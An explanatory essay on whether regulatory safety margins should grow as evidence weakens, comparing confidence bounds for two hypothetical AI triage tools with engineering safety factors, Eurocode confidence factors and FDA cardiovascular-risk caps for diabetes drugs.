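# Matching safety margins to the strength of the evidence

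## What it means to match a safety margin to the evidence

A safety margin is the difference between the level of safety an approving body requires and the level that would be enough if everyone knew exactly how the product would behave. Engineers leave a margin when they build a bridge to hold more than its expected load. Drug regulators leave one when they require more than a favorable average in a trial. They do this largely because their evidence is incomplete. Nobody can test the bridge under all the traffic it will carry, and the trial enrolled only a few thousand of the millions of people who may take the drug.

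If a safety margin is there to cover ignorance, its size should perhaps depend on how much is known. The issue comes up often with AI systems, because their safety evidence tends to be new. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives several reasons: developers discover what a model can do after training it, evaluators often have no stable right answer to score against, and a supplier may update the underlying model without telling the organization that uses it. Engineers, regulators and decision theorists disagree about whether such a system should have to perform better than a well-tested one to be approved.

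### Two triage tools with the same error rate

An AI tool for medical triage reads a patient's description of symptoms and recommends how urgently to seek care. Suppose a regulator will approve a tool that makes at most 1 serious error per 1,000 uses, where a serious error is telling someone who needs an emergency department to wait. System A made 50 serious errors in 100,000 uses, and System B made 1 in 2,000 uses. Both have a measured error rate of 0.5 per 1,000, half the permitted rate, so a regulator who looked only at the measured rate would approve both.

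(Real tools do worse, at least on test questions. In *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, three current chatbots each gave 150 answers about respiratory cases, and the numbers of severely under-urgent answers were 2, 5 and 8. That is 13 to 53 per 1,000.)

A single error is very little evidence about B's true error rate, since one more would have doubled the measured rate and one fewer would have made it zero. Statisticians express this uncertainty with an upper confidence bound, a limit calculated from the data by a method that gives too low a value only a stated share of the time, here 5 percent. For rare and independent errors they use the Poisson distribution, in which the chance of exactly k errors is e^(−μ) × μ^k / k! when the average count is μ. The bound is the value of μ at which a count at or below the observed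 one would have only a 5 percent chance.

If B averages μ errors in 2,000 uses, the chance of seeing 0 or 1 errors is e^(−μ) × (1 + μ), which falls to 5 percent when μ reaches 4.74. That is about 2.4 errors per 1,000 uses, well over the permitted rate. The same calculation for A's 50 errors gives an average of 63.3 in 100,000 uses, or 0.63 per 1,000, which is comfortably under the permitted rate. A tool that truly fails twice per 1,000 uses would match or beat B's record about 9 percent of the time but would essentially never match A's.

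B could not have passed on 2,000 uses, even with no errors. With zero errors, the equation reduces to e^(−μ) = 0.05, so μ is almost exactly 3 and the upper bound is 3 in 2,000, or 1.5 per 1,000, which is still above the permitted rate. This is an example of the rule of three, under which the 95 percent upper bound on the rate is about 3/n when n trials produce no events. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug-safety evidence, dates the rule's first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. Lowering the bound to 1 per 1,000 takes about 3,000 error-free uses. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gets 2,995 for AI safety tests by using the exact binomial formula instead of the Poisson approximation.

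Three thousand is a large number by the standards of some fields. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) generally recommends that 1,500 people take a new drug before approval if the drug is for long-term treatment of a condition that does not threaten life. If none of the 1,500 has a particular side effect, the upper bound on its rate is still 2 per 1,000.

The rule also assumes that someone checked for harm. For *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026) searched for studies of such tools with real patients and found four, none of them on machine learning or generative AI. No study reported a serious adverse event due to the tools, but the review's outcome table marks adverse events as "not assessed" in all four. The pooled analysis covered 1,303 patients. If researchers had followed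 all of them and found no harm, the bound would have been 2.3 per 1,000, but the rule can't be applied here because the studies did not assess adverse events.

### The bar, the margin and the two mistakes

The performance bar is the level of measured safety a system must reach to be approved. Someone has to choose that level, and more testing cannot determine it. In *Bounding the Black Box* (2026), a public authority sets the acceptable failure rate as a normative decision before any technical checking starts, and a system is certified only if the upper bound on its failure rate does not exceed that figure.

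For the triage tools, if the regulator caps the upper bound at 1 per 1,000, the measured rate must be below 1 per 1,000, and how far below depends on the size of the test. The figures below are calculated with the Poisson formula.

| Uses in the test | Most errors a passing tool can make | Highest passing measured rate, per 1,000 | Chance that a tool with a true rate of 0.5 per 1,000 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
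| 2,000 | no result passes | none | 0% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0 | 22% |
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.2 | 29% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.4 | 44% |
| 20,000 | 12 | 0.6 | 79% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.83 | over 99% |

With perfect evidence, a measured rate of 1 per 1,000 would be enough, so the safety margin is the difference between 1 and the number in the third column. It is 0.17 per 1,000 for a test of A's size and 0.6 per 1,000 for a test of 10,000 uses. The margin grows as the amount of evidence falls, without a separate decision to treat new systems more harshly. Much of the dispute is about whether a regulator should add to this margin.

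A regulator makes a false approval when it approves a system it should have refused, and a false rejection when it refuses one it should have approved. Suppose the regulator tests each tool on 2,000 uses and approves it whenever the measured failure rate is within the limit of 1 per 1,000, which allows up to two errors. A tool that truly fails 2 times per 1,000 is approved 24 percent of the time, and a good tool that truly fails 0.5 times per 1,000 is rejected 8 percent of the time. If the regulator instead requires 3,000 uses without an error, it approves the bad tool only about 0.25 percent of the time but rejects the good one 78 percent of the time. Only a larger test reduces both mistakes. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) discusses a system whose true failure rate is about half the limit, as in this example, and sets a tolerated rate for each mistake before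 calculating how many cases to run.

The 95 percent attached to a confidence bound describes how often the method works, not the probability that B's true rate is below 2.4 per 1,000. That probability requires a prior, meaning the probabilities someone assigns before seeing the new evidence. As a simplified example, if B's true rate can only be 0.5 or 2 per 1,000, one error in 2,000 uses has a 37 percent chance under the lower rate and a 7 percent chance under the higher one, so it favors the lower rate by about five to one. A reviewer who began at even odds would end up 83 percent confident that B has the lower rate, while a skeptic who began at 10 percent would end up at 36 percent. With A's record, both would become practically certain. Priors matter most when there is little data, which is also when people are most likely to disagree about them.

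### Variability, sampling uncertainty and model uncertainty

Variability means real differences between patients, occasions or parts, which more data can describe but not remove. Suppose 30 of A's 50 errors fell among 5,000 users who reported trouble breathing. Their error rate is 6 per 1,000, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 for everyone else, and another 100,000 uses would only confirm the difference. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, found a similar concentration of errors when they gave OpenAI's consumer health tool cases written by clinicians. In 33 of 64 answers to emergencies, the tool recommended care within 24 to 48 hours when the patient needed an emergency department immediately. Asthma accounted for 28 of those 33 errors. The tool made no such errors in 128 answers on four textbook emergencies,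 including stroke.

Sampling uncertainty is doubt about a rate or average because the testers observed few cases. B's single error is a simple example. The number of uses can make this doubt look smaller than it is. The 64 emergency answers came from four written cases covering two illnesses, with 16 variants of each case, so they are much better evidence about those four cases than about emergencies in general. NIST, the US government's standards institute, calculates a model's accuracy on the questions in a benchmark differently from its accuracy on the wider universe of similar questions. Kaur offers a rough correction. If B's 2,000 uses were 200 scenarios with ten variants each, and results within a scenario had a correlation of 0.1, they would carry about as much information as 1,050 independent uses. Even a record with no errors would then give a bound of about 2.9 per 1,000.

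Model uncertainty is doubt about whether the test, theory or argument represents the real situation. Suppose B earned its record on tidy case descriptions written by doctors, but its eventual users are frightened people who leave things out. The Poisson formula does not account for that difference. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) ran the same four emergency cases through six general-purpose models (they did not test ChatGPT Health itself). With the original prompt, which forced the model to pick one of four letters, 17 percent of answers were not urgent enough. With a patient-style version of the case, the figure was 21 percent when the models had to pick a letter and 50 percent when they replied in free text. Some of the gap may come from scoring, since every free-text failure was advice to get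 care the same day, which the graders had to fit onto a four-point scale.

The effect could also run the other way. On a separate asthma case, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 runs when forced to answer with a letter, and in all 25 when allowed to answer in free text. Twenty-five runs are enough to establish each result, but even a thousand more would not show which format is closer to how people use the model at home. Kaur states the general point mathematically: a clean result on one distribution of inputs places no upper limit on harm under a different distribution, unless some further assumption links the two.

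A's long record does not protect against this. If A's supplier replaces the underlying model next month, the 100,000 uses will be evidence about the old product, and the bound of 0.63 per 1,000 will no longer apply.

### What a regulator can do about weak evidence

The regulator could demand better performance from B, for instance by requiring a measured rate of at most 0.25 errors per 1,000 uses from any tool with fewer than 10,000 uses. On a test of 2,000 uses, that rate allows half an error, so in practice B would have to make none. Structural engineers build in a similar margin with safety factors, which set a structure's strength at a multiple of its expected load.

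Demanding more evidence keeps the permitted error rate the same but requires more testing of B. Because B has already made one error, it needs about 4,750 uses in total, with no further error, before its bound falls to 1 per 1,000. A second error raises that total to about 6,300. If B keeps making errors at its present rate, it will pass after about 12,000 uses and six errors. *CORE-RL* (2026), on software agents that learn by trial and error, shows that each failure also raises the number of runs required under a looser standard. Certifying a failure rate of 5 percent with 90 percent confidence takes 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two.

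The ordinary bound holds only for a sample size fixed in advance, so a developer who checks it every day and stops when the result happens to look good will approve too often. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, constructed a bound that stays valid however often the developer checks it. It applies to a related quantity, the chance that the next use will produce a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. The developer stops testing once the bound drops below a chosen threshold.

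Limiting exposure means using B on a small scale, perhaps in a few clinics where a nurse reads every recommendation. If B's true rate of serious errors is as high as its upper bound, B would make about 5 such errors in 2,000 further patients, compared with about 2,400 in a million.

Or the regulator could change nothing and treat the two tools alike. The measured rate is the same for both, and people who have no triage tool may come to harm while B's maker collects more data. The FDA's *Consideration of Uncertainty in Making Benefit-Risk Determinations in Medical Device Premarket Approvals* (2019) partly supports this approach. It counts the benefits of earlier access among the factors that determine how much uncertainty is acceptable, and for some breakthrough devices it allows the maker to gather part of the data after approval. Under the FDA's 2005 drug guidance, the agency will generally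 accept less uncertainty about a drug's risks when the drug's benefits are smaller.

There are five competing positions on how to choose among these responses. The first, common in engineering, is that the required performance should rise as the evidence weakens, so B should have to do better than A. The second is that every applicant should have to prove, with a stated confidence, that it meets the same standard. Third, decision theorists who reason from expected value would approve a tool whenever its probable benefits outweigh its probable harms, given a prior and how bad each kind of mistake would be. Others reply that weak evidence may not support any single set of probabilities, a condition they call ambiguity, and that the regulator should then favor options that perform tolerably under every plausible set. The fifth position is to keep the standard unchanged but limit how many people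 a poorly tested system can reach, expanding its use as evidence accumulates.

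## The case for larger margins when evidence is weaker

Structural engineers have long built parts heavier when they know little about the material or the load. Hansson (2006), in *Safe Design*, notes that the Oxford English Dictionary's earliest example of the term "safety factor" comes from an engineering manual of 1858, and that a German railroad engineer recommended a factor of 2 for parts in tension in the 1860s. Those early factors were round numbers. Engineers can now calculate a factor from the uncertainty, and that calculation is probably the best argument for requiring a larger margin for System B, the triage tool with 2,000 uses behind it, than for System A, which has 100,000.

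### How uncertainty sets the size of the factor

A column fails if its load S exceeds its strength R, and the engineer knows neither exactly. If both follow lognormal distributions, their logarithms follow the ordinary bell curve, and so does the difference ln R − ln S. The column fails when that difference is below zero. The mean of the difference is the logarithm of the safety factor, which is the ratio of the median strength to the median load. The standard deviation of the difference is roughly √(V_R² + V_S²), where each V is a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of a quantity divided by its mean).

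The designer then decides how many standard deviations should separate the average difference from zero. Engineers call this number the reliability index and write it as β. Solving for the factor gives:

safety factor = exp(β × √(V_R² + V_S²))

A β of 3 corresponds to a failure chance of about 1 in 740. To reach that target, the column needs a factor of about 1.57 if the combined uncertainty (the square root in the formula) is 0.15, and about 2.46 if it is 0.30. Keeping the factor at 1.57 when the uncertainty is 0.30 would lower β to 1.5 and raise the failure chance to about 1 in 15.

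The formula treats real differences among columns and the engineer's ignorance about them the same way, since both go into V. Suppose the load is known, the columns in a batch vary by 15 percent, and the engineer estimates their typical strength from n tests. The average of those tests is uncertain by 0.15/√n, so the total uncertainty is 0.15 × √(1 + 1/n). At the same β of 3, the engineer needs a factor of 1.89 with one test, 1.65 with four, and 1.57 with unlimited tests.

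All three engineers are aiming for the same 1-in-740 chance of failure. The one with a single test has to build a column about 20 percent stronger than the one with unlimited tests, because equal safety requires a larger margin when the evidence is weaker. On this view, a regulator who held A and B to the same measured performance would be accepting a higher chance of harm from B.

Real codes do not follow the formula exactly. Franchin and Noto (2023), in *Reliability-based partial factors for seismic design and assessment*, derived factors for earthquakes by reducing the problem to two lognormal variables, as above. Reaching the same reliability everywhere required one factor on strength and another on load, and the load factor varied by site. European practice does not use this approach, so they proposed a corrected factor on strength alone that engineers can use at any site.

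### Aircraft castings and spacecraft

Aircraft makers form some parts, called castings, by pouring molten metal into a mold. The metal can solidify with voids inside, and X-rays reveal only voids above a certain size, provided the inspector is skilled enough to spot them. According to *Casting Factors* (2014), guidance from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, an early manual required castings in an airplane's primary structure to have an additional strength factor of 2.0. Regulators later set the extra factor at 1.25 for critical castings, those whose failure could bring down the airplane or seriously injure someone on board. Today a manufacturer can use 1.0, which means no extra strength, if it qualifies its casting process.

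For qualification, a foundry typically samples at least 10 melts, with up to 10 castings from each. It inspects the entire surface of every test casting, X-rays the important internal areas, and then cuts up all the castings for strength tests. In most cases the coefficient of variation must be no more than 3.5 percent for ultimate tensile strength (the stress at which the metal breaks) and 4.0 percent for yield strength (the stress at which it bends permanently). The FAA treats those limits as equivalent to the variability of wrought metal such as plate and bar. The foundry must then show that its production castings match the test castings, and keep monitoring the process. If it changes the process, it must study and test the differences.

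To qualify for the lower factor of 1.0, a foundry needs good evidence that its castings vary little. A foundry that ran a thousand tests and found that its castings vary by 10 percent would know its process extremely well but still wouldn't qualify. The FAA also gives a reason for the factor that has less to do with variability, which is that strength figures from one casting may not apply to another, even when both follow the same specification. The same doubt about whether evidence transfers arises when a supplier changes the model underneath an AI product.

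Spacecraft engineers grade the factor by the kind of testing they do. Under NASA's *Structural Design and Test Factors of Safety for Spaceflight Hardware* (2014), an unpressurized glass part on a robotic spacecraft needs a factor of 3.0 if the project proof-tests it and 5.0 if the project relies on analysis alone. Skipping the test therefore means designing the part for two-thirds more load. In composite structures, NASA requires 1.4 or 1.5 in uniform material but 2.0 in safety-critical areas around joints and changes of thickness, where engineers have trouble calculating the stresses. (Some differences in NASA's tables have another cause. The yield factor for metal rises from 1.0 to 1.25 when a project tests the actual flight hardware instead of a copy, because the hardware has to survive the test undamaged.)

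Projects that want to skip strength tests on a metal structure generally need larger safety factors, but NASA warns that a larger factor alone does not justify skipping them. The project needs a further reason, such as a simple design with obvious load paths or a close resemblance to a structure that engineers have already tested. For pressurized glass, NASA requires both analysis and a proof test. The standard also depends on well-defined loads and well-characterized materials, so NASA is using margins to cover the remaining doubt about things it mostly understands.

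The European rules split the doubt into pieces and multiply. ECSS's *Structural factors of safety for spaceflight hardware*, a standard from a body that joins the European Space Agency with national agencies and industry, includes a "model factor" for uncertainty in the mathematical models of a structure. A typical value is 1.2 for a satellite at the start of a new development, and engineers can reduce it to 1.0 as test measurements come to agree with the model. A separate "project factor" allows for an immature design, and can also come down as development proceeds. Joints and breaks in composite material typically get another 1.2, so a joint in a brand-new satellite would carry an extra 1.44 from the model and local factors together. For launch vehicles, one more factor covers poorly understood failure modes and zones that nobody has tested. ECSS adds that its safety factors do not cover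 "a lack of engineering effort". (Toxicologists multiply in much the same way when they divide a dose found safe in animals by several uncertainty factors.)

Within limits, these rules let the developer choose between a larger margin and more testing. A satellite maker can accept the extra weight or run the tests, and will presumably do whichever is cheaper. A regulator who set a stricter standard for B and promised to relax it as evidence came in would be offering B's maker a similar choice.

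### How much is one test worth?

An engineer who checks an old concrete building for earthquake safety has to investigate the materials already in it. The 2005 version of Eurocode 8, the European earthquake code, sorts these investigations into three knowledge levels, according to how much the engineer has learned about the geometry, the reinforcement details and the materials. The engineer then divides the average measured strength by a "confidence factor", with recommended values of 1.35 for limited knowledge, 1.20 for normal and 1.00 for full. If concrete samples average 27 megapascals, the engineer can count on 20, 22.5 or 27, depending on the knowledge level.

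The evidence behind these levels can be very thin. The required number of tests depends on the number of floors and types of structural element. In a one-story building with different concrete in its beams and its columns, the code can be read as requiring one test of each concrete for limited knowledge, two for normal and three for full. Romão, Guedes and colleagues (2008), in *Adequacy of the EC8-Part 3 Proposed Confidence Factors*, asked whether the factors were large enough for samples that small. They calculated how far an average of n tests might overshoot the true mean:

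CF = 1 + z × CoV/√n

CoV is the concrete's coefficient of variation, and z depends on the confidence the engineer wants (1.645 for 95 percent). With one test, 20 percent variation and 95 percent confidence, the formula gives 1.33, close to the code's 1.35. The reasoning is the same as for the upper bound on a triage tool's error rate, but the result is a ratio.

The table compares the code with their results for 20 percent variation and normally distributed strength. The last column applies their formula at 95 percent confidence throughout.

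| Knowledge level | Tests | Factor in the code | Confidence chosen by Romão and colleagues | Their factor | Factor at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | 1 | 1.35 | 95% | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| Normal | 2 | 1.20 | 90% | 1.18 | 1.23 |
| Full | 3 | 1.00 | 75% | 1.08 | 1.19 |

Romão and colleagues lowered the confidence at the higher levels because an engineer who knows more has less uncertainty to cover. But the √n in the formula already accounts for the extra tests, so they counted the same knowledge twice. They also first set the middle level at 85 percent, which gave 1.15, and raised it to 90 percent after seeing that the result still agreed with the code. These choices all favored the code, but its top-level factor of 1.00 still failed, and they suggested about 1.10 instead. At 95 percent confidence, justifying 1.10 would take 11 tests, and no number of tests would justify exactly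 1.00.

These results depend partly on their assumptions. Twenty percent was the top of the range they considered, so many buildings would need a smaller margin. But using a lognormal distribution raises the one-test result to 1.39, and the formula assumes that the engineer already knows how much the concrete varies, which a single test cannot show. The formula also covers only material strength, so it would not account for builders leaving out half the reinforcing bars. The code's 1.35 is therefore about right for uncertainty in material strength, but it leaves almost no margin for other errors.

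The confidence factor also covers less than the reliability formula. It guards only against error in the engineer's estimate of average strength, so it shrinks toward 1 as tests accumulate. The reliability factor in the earlier example levels off at 1.57, because some columns are weaker than average no matter how many the engineer tests.

### What the revised Eurocode changed

Doubts about the scheme came early. *Adequacy of a single confidence factor to account for epistemic uncertainty* (2009) describes a simulation of the whole assessment procedure that revealed several aspects needing refinement. In *Second generation Eurocode 8 Part 3*, a presentation on the draft revision, Franchin (2021) called the old values "judgemental". Franchin also pointed out that the scheme was inconsistent, because the knowledge level depended on geometry, details and materials, but the resulting factor changed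 only the material strength.

The draft went back to something like the lognormal formula. An engineer calculates the median resistance of a structural member and divides it by a factor that grows exponentially with the total uncertainty. That total combines, as a sum of squares, the error in the resistance formula and the uncertainty in its inputs. Investigating the building reduces only the input uncertainty.

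The error in the formulas is large. Franchin reported that laboratory measurements of how far a member can rotate before it fails scattered around the predictions with coefficients of variation of 35 and 42 percent. Knowing more about a particular building does little to reduce that error. In one example, a concrete member with short overlaps between its reinforcing bars, the draft factor was 1.67 with minimal knowledge of the details and 1.57 with the best knowledge. The drafters were still setting the overall level by matching the resistance implied by the 2005 code. The final version came out in September 2025, and the foreword to the British edition, BSI's *Eurocode 8* (2025), describes factors that depend on the knowledge level and are intended to achieve a target reliability. The 2005 edition remains available in Britain until March 2028.

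Giusto, Cattari and Lagomarsino (2023), in *A risk-based definition of the confidence factor*, tested the draft on masonry. Its factors were 1.9, 1.8 and 1.7, which barely fall as knowledge improves, because no inspection reduces the uncertainty about how far a wall can lean sideways before it fails. They simulated 100 versions of a building for each state of knowledge, based on a school in Visso that the central Italian earthquakes of 2016 and 2017 had damaged. The draft rules almost always erred on the safe side, by a wide margin. The Italian code, which uses the old factors of 1.35, 1.20 and 1.00, was generally cautious at the lowest knowledge level but too optimistic at the two higher ones, where it lowered the factor more than the extra knowledge justified.

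As an alternative, Giusto and colleagues calculated factors that would give a building the same yearly chance of collapse at any knowledge level. The factors were at least 1.48, 1.21 and 1.09, from the lowest knowledge level to the highest. Engineers apply these to the ground acceleration a building can withstand, so they are not directly comparable with the other factors. Investigation lowers the factor considerably in this calculation because uncertainty about the materials starts out twice as large as uncertainty about the lean. An engineer who knew the materials perfectly would still need a factor of about 1.08.

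A's 100,000 uses nearly eliminate sampling uncertainty, but they do little to reduce the chance that both tools' tests misrepresent real patients. If most of the doubt is about whether the tests are representative, a regulator following the engineers' logic should demand a substantial margin from both tools, and only a slightly larger one from B. The discount should depend on how much of the doubt the evidence removes, and the number of test cases can be a poor guide to that.

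### Failures that the calculation leaves out

All these formulas need a number for V. Hansson, a philosopher of technology, argues that safety factors also guard against things for which nobody has a number. He lists five sources of failure from the standard accounts of structural mechanics:

1. loads higher than the engineer foresaw
2. material worse than the engineer foresaw
3. an imperfect theory of how the structure fails
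4. failure mechanisms that nobody knows about
5. human error, for example in the design

Engineers can often describe loads and materials with probability distributions, but they tend to have little data on the extremes. Suppose a part's typical strength is 1.5 times a known load and varies by 10 percent. If strength follows a lognormal distribution, the part fails about 1 time in 40,000. If it follows a normal distribution, the part fails about 1 time in 2,300. An engineer would need an enormous number of tests to tell which distribution is right, because the two curves are almost the same near the middle.

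The other three sources are mistakes in the theory or in its use. Hansson doubts that any calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is itself wrong, but extra strength can still help. A column with twice the necessary strength will survive many errors its designer never thought of, including a moderate arithmetic mistake.

Hansson's best-known example is a shipbuilder who presents a convincing plan for an unsinkable ship. The risk analysis puts the chance of sinking incredibly low, and according to a cost-benefit analysis, lifeboats would cost more than a billion dollars per life saved, money that could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson thinks a good engineer should still install lifeboats, because the calculations may be wrong and a sinking without lifeboats would be a disaster. The Titanic had lifeboats for only about half the people aboard because its builders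 trusted the watertight compartments.

The argument is persuasive about lifeboats, but it supports larger safety factors less directly. Lifeboats work even if every assumption about the hull is false, whereas a thicker hull depends on some of the same assumptions as the original. Whether added margin can make up for a mistaken safety argument is a separate dispute. The argument also sets no obvious limit on spending. If a billion dollars per life is not too much to spend on the chance that the analysts are wrong, it is hard to say what would be. A defender of cost-benefit analysis could accept the lifeboats and still insist on at least a rough estimate of how often such analyses fail.

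### A factor of 1.5 can mean almost anything

Suzanne Lacasse of the Norwegian Geotechnical Institute raises a different objection, based on work on landslides. Engineers judge a slope by dividing the strength of the soil by the forces pulling it down, and many treat a result of 1.5 as safe. Lacasse (2022) points out that slopes with a factor of 1.5 can have very different probabilities of failure, depending on how uncertain the soil properties are. She calls it "not logical" that codes, because of regulation or tradition, require the same factor for well-studied and poorly studied ground.

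The lognormal formula shows how wide the range can be. These figures all assume a factor of 1.5.

| Combined uncertainty | β | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 4.1 | about 1 in 40,000 |
| 0.15 | 2.7 | about 1 in 290 |
| 0.20 | 2.0 | about 1 in 47 |
| 0.30 | 1.35 | about 1 in 11 |

People who hear that a slope "meets 1.5" tend to assume it is safe and no uncertainty remains. Lacasse wants engineers to keep calculating the factor of safety but to add an explicit risk analysis and repeat it as conditions change. At Gjerdrum in Norway, where a landslide killed 11 people in December 2020, the slope's calculated factor was very low. But it had been that low for a long time, so it could not explain why the slope gave way when it did. Years of erosion by a creek at the foot of the slope, made worse by building and farming upstream, helped set off the slide.

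This objection to fixed factors doesn't weaken the case for matching the margin to the evidence, and arguably strengthens it, because the table uses the same formula in reverse. But it does count against crude versions of the idea, such as a single higher bar for every "new" AI system. One new system might have an uncertainty of 0.15 and another 0.30, so the same bar would leave them with very different chances of causing harm.

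Hansson and Lacasse disagree about how far to trust the probabilities. Hansson would object that the 1 in 40,000 in the table's first row changes with the choice of distribution. NASA keeps the traditional fixed factors because experience has shown them to be adequate, and approves probabilistic criteria only case by case. A sensible compromise would be to calculate the part of the margin that covers measurable uncertainty and then add an allowance for the rest. But no formula gives the size of the allowance. Structural engineers can draw on many decades of experience with buildings and aircraft, including those that failed, while a regulator of AI systems has far less evidence.

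### What would count as extra strength in software?

Hansson mentions software only in passing, as an area where adequate probabilities for unexpected failures are hard to find. That difficulty is a reason for caution, but it doesn't settle what a software developer could add as a safety margin in place of extra steel.

The most obvious margin is a lower error rate, and Philip Koopman, who works on the safety of automated vehicles, has suggested factors of 10 to 100. But it is hard to show that a system has such a margin. An engineer can load a column to 1.4 times its design load and learn a great deal from one test. The maker of a triage tool needs about 3,000 error-free uses to show that its error rate is below a limit of 1 per 1,000, and about 30,000 to show that the rate is ten times lower than that. B, by definition, lacks that much evidence. If the regulator instead looks only at the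 measured rate, a tool with no errors in 2,000 uses would meet any limit, however strict.

A column that holds ten tons will also hold five, so success under a heavy load is evidence about every lighter one. Software lacks this property, since a triage tool can recognize a stroke every time and still miss an asthma attack. In the asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave to Gemini 3.1 Pro, a tester who used only the free-text format would have recorded an error rate of zero and missed every failure with forced letter answers. A safety factor of 10, or even 100, would not have corrected that estimate, because zero multiplied by any factor is still zero.

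A margin can work where the shift between test and use is moderate and fairly stable. In the same researchers' main experiment, answers that were not urgent enough were roughly three times as common with patient-style cases and free text as with the original prompt. If the same ratio held for other tools, a regulator who had only results from the original prompt could divide the permitted rate by three. ECSS's model factor works similarly, and its typical value of 1.2 is based on experience with earlier satellites. For triage tools, someone would first have to measure the ratio on many systems.

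A cautious threshold is closer to added steel. Suppose B estimates the chance that a patient needs an emergency department and sends the patient there whenever the estimate exceeds 5 percent. If its maker lowered the threshold to 1 percent, more people would make unnecessary trips, but fewer who needed urgent care would stay home. Like a heavier beam, the lower threshold makes the dangerous kind of failure less likely. The maker can estimate how many unnecessary trips it would add, and doesn't need to learn which patients B gets wrong. The lower threshold protects against modest errors in B's estimates but not large ones. If B puts the chance at 0.1 percent for someone in the middle of a severe asthma attack, that person stays home under either threshold.

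## The case for one fixed standard, proved with confidence

A regulator can require every tool to meet the same limit, proved with the same confidence, without asking more of System B because it is new. B's short record still counts against it, because the upper bound on its rate of serious errors is above the limit of 1 per 1,000 uses, while System A's is below.

Defenders of this view think the confidence bound already includes the right penalty for limited data, because a tool tested on fewer cases needs a better measured rate to pass. If the regulator also halved the limit for tools with little data, it would be penalizing their makers twice for the same missing cases.

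A fixed limit also treats patients alike. Someone having a heart attack is in as much danger if B tells them to wait as if A does, so it is hard to see why the tolerable rate of such errors should differ. A fixed limit also lets B's maker estimate in advance how many cases it will need.

But the bound covers only sampling uncertainty. A regulator who relies on it has to handle model uncertainty through other rules, such as those on who takes part in a study and how long it lasts. Drug approval offers good examples of both.

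### Heart attacks and diabetes drugs

Regulators approve diabetes drugs largely because they lower blood sugar, but cardiovascular disease is the leading cause of death among people with diabetes. In *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008), the FDA asked makers of new drugs for type 2 diabetes to show that the drugs did not add too much to that risk. Makers had to divide the rate of heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths among patients on the drug by the rate in a control group. Before approval, the upper bound of the two-sided 95 percent confidence interval for this ratio had to be below 1.8. If the bound fell between 1.3 and 1.8, the maker could generally sell the drug but had to run a further trial to show that the bound was below 1.3.

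Every new drug faced the same two caps, but how well it had to perform in its trials depended on how many events (heart attacks, strokes and deaths) those trials recorded. For two groups of equal size, the upper bound is roughly the measured ratio multiplied by exp(3.92/√d), where d is the total number of events. The table uses this formula.

| Events in the trials | Highest measured ratio that passes the 1.8 cap | Highest measured ratio that passes the 1.3 cap | Chance that a harmless drug passes the 1.3 cap |
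|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.03 | 0.75 | 15% |
| 122 | 1.26 | 0.91 | 30% |
| 250 | 1.40 | 1.01 | 55% |
| 611 | 1.54 | 1.11 | 90% |
| 2,000 | 1.65 | 1.19 | over 99% |

With only 50 events, a drug could pass the stricter 1.3 cap only if it appeared to reduce events by a quarter. A harmless drug needs about 122 events to have a 90 percent chance of passing the 1.8 cap, and about 611 to have the same chance of passing the 1.3 cap. If 2 percent of patients have an event each year, collecting 611 events takes about 30,000 patient-years.

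The FDA also considered the measured ratio, warning that 1.5 would not be reassuring even with an upper bound below 1.8. With 611 events, the interval around 1.5 runs from about 1.28 to 1.76, so the drug would pass the first cap even though it almost certainly causes harm. Passing shows only that the harm is smaller than a generous cap.

The agency also asked for trials to include higher-risk patients, such as elderly people and people with advanced disease or damaged kidneys, because they would take the drug after approval. Trials would probably have to last at least two years instead of the usual three to six months. Both requirements concerned how well the evidence represented real use.

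By 2020 many companies had finished their heart trials. None of the trials had found an increased risk of ischemic events, which occur when something blocks the blood supply, and some had found a lower risk. The FDA went on to approve two drugs, Jardiance and Victoza, for reducing the risk of cardiovascular death, according to *FDA revamps safety testing for new type 2 diabetes*, a report from RAPS, a society of regulatory professionals.

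In October 2018 the FDA asked its outside advisers how useful each cap was. The advisers still wanted enough safety data before approval, including data on heart problems not caused by clogged arteries. But they thought the agency should require later trials when a particular drug showed warning signs, instead of applying one rule to every drug. In its draft *Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus* (2020), the FDA withdrew the 2008 guidance and replaced the caps with minimum amounts of data, including 4,000 patient-years on the drug in late-stage trials, 1,500 patients treated for at least a year, and 600 patients who already have cardiovascular disease.

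A company that met the new minimum and had a control group of equal size would see about 160 events, again assuming an event rate of 2 percent a year. If the measured ratio were exactly 1, the upper bound would be about 1.36. That would have satisfied the old rule for approval but not the one for after approval.

The clean results do not show that the caps were pointless. The drugs may simply have been safe, or companies may have dropped risky candidates because they knew a heart trial was coming. The trials also revealed benefits that companies might otherwise never have looked for. Still, each clean result was some evidence about the next drug, at least if it worked in a similar way, and the fixed caps gave the FDA no way to use that evidence, so the tenth drug needed as many events as the first.

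### Proving that a new drug is no worse than an old one

When a good treatment exists, it is often unethical to give patients a placebo. A company can instead compare its drug with the existing one and show that it is not worse by more than a set amount, called the non-inferiority margin. (This margin is a permitted loss, so a smaller one is stricter, unlike a safety margin.)

In its draft *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026), the FDA points out that similar results in both groups of these trials could mean that both drugs worked or that neither did. Without a placebo group, the only evidence that the old drug works comes from earlier trials, whose patients may have been different. Regulators therefore discount the old drug's effect before they set the margin.

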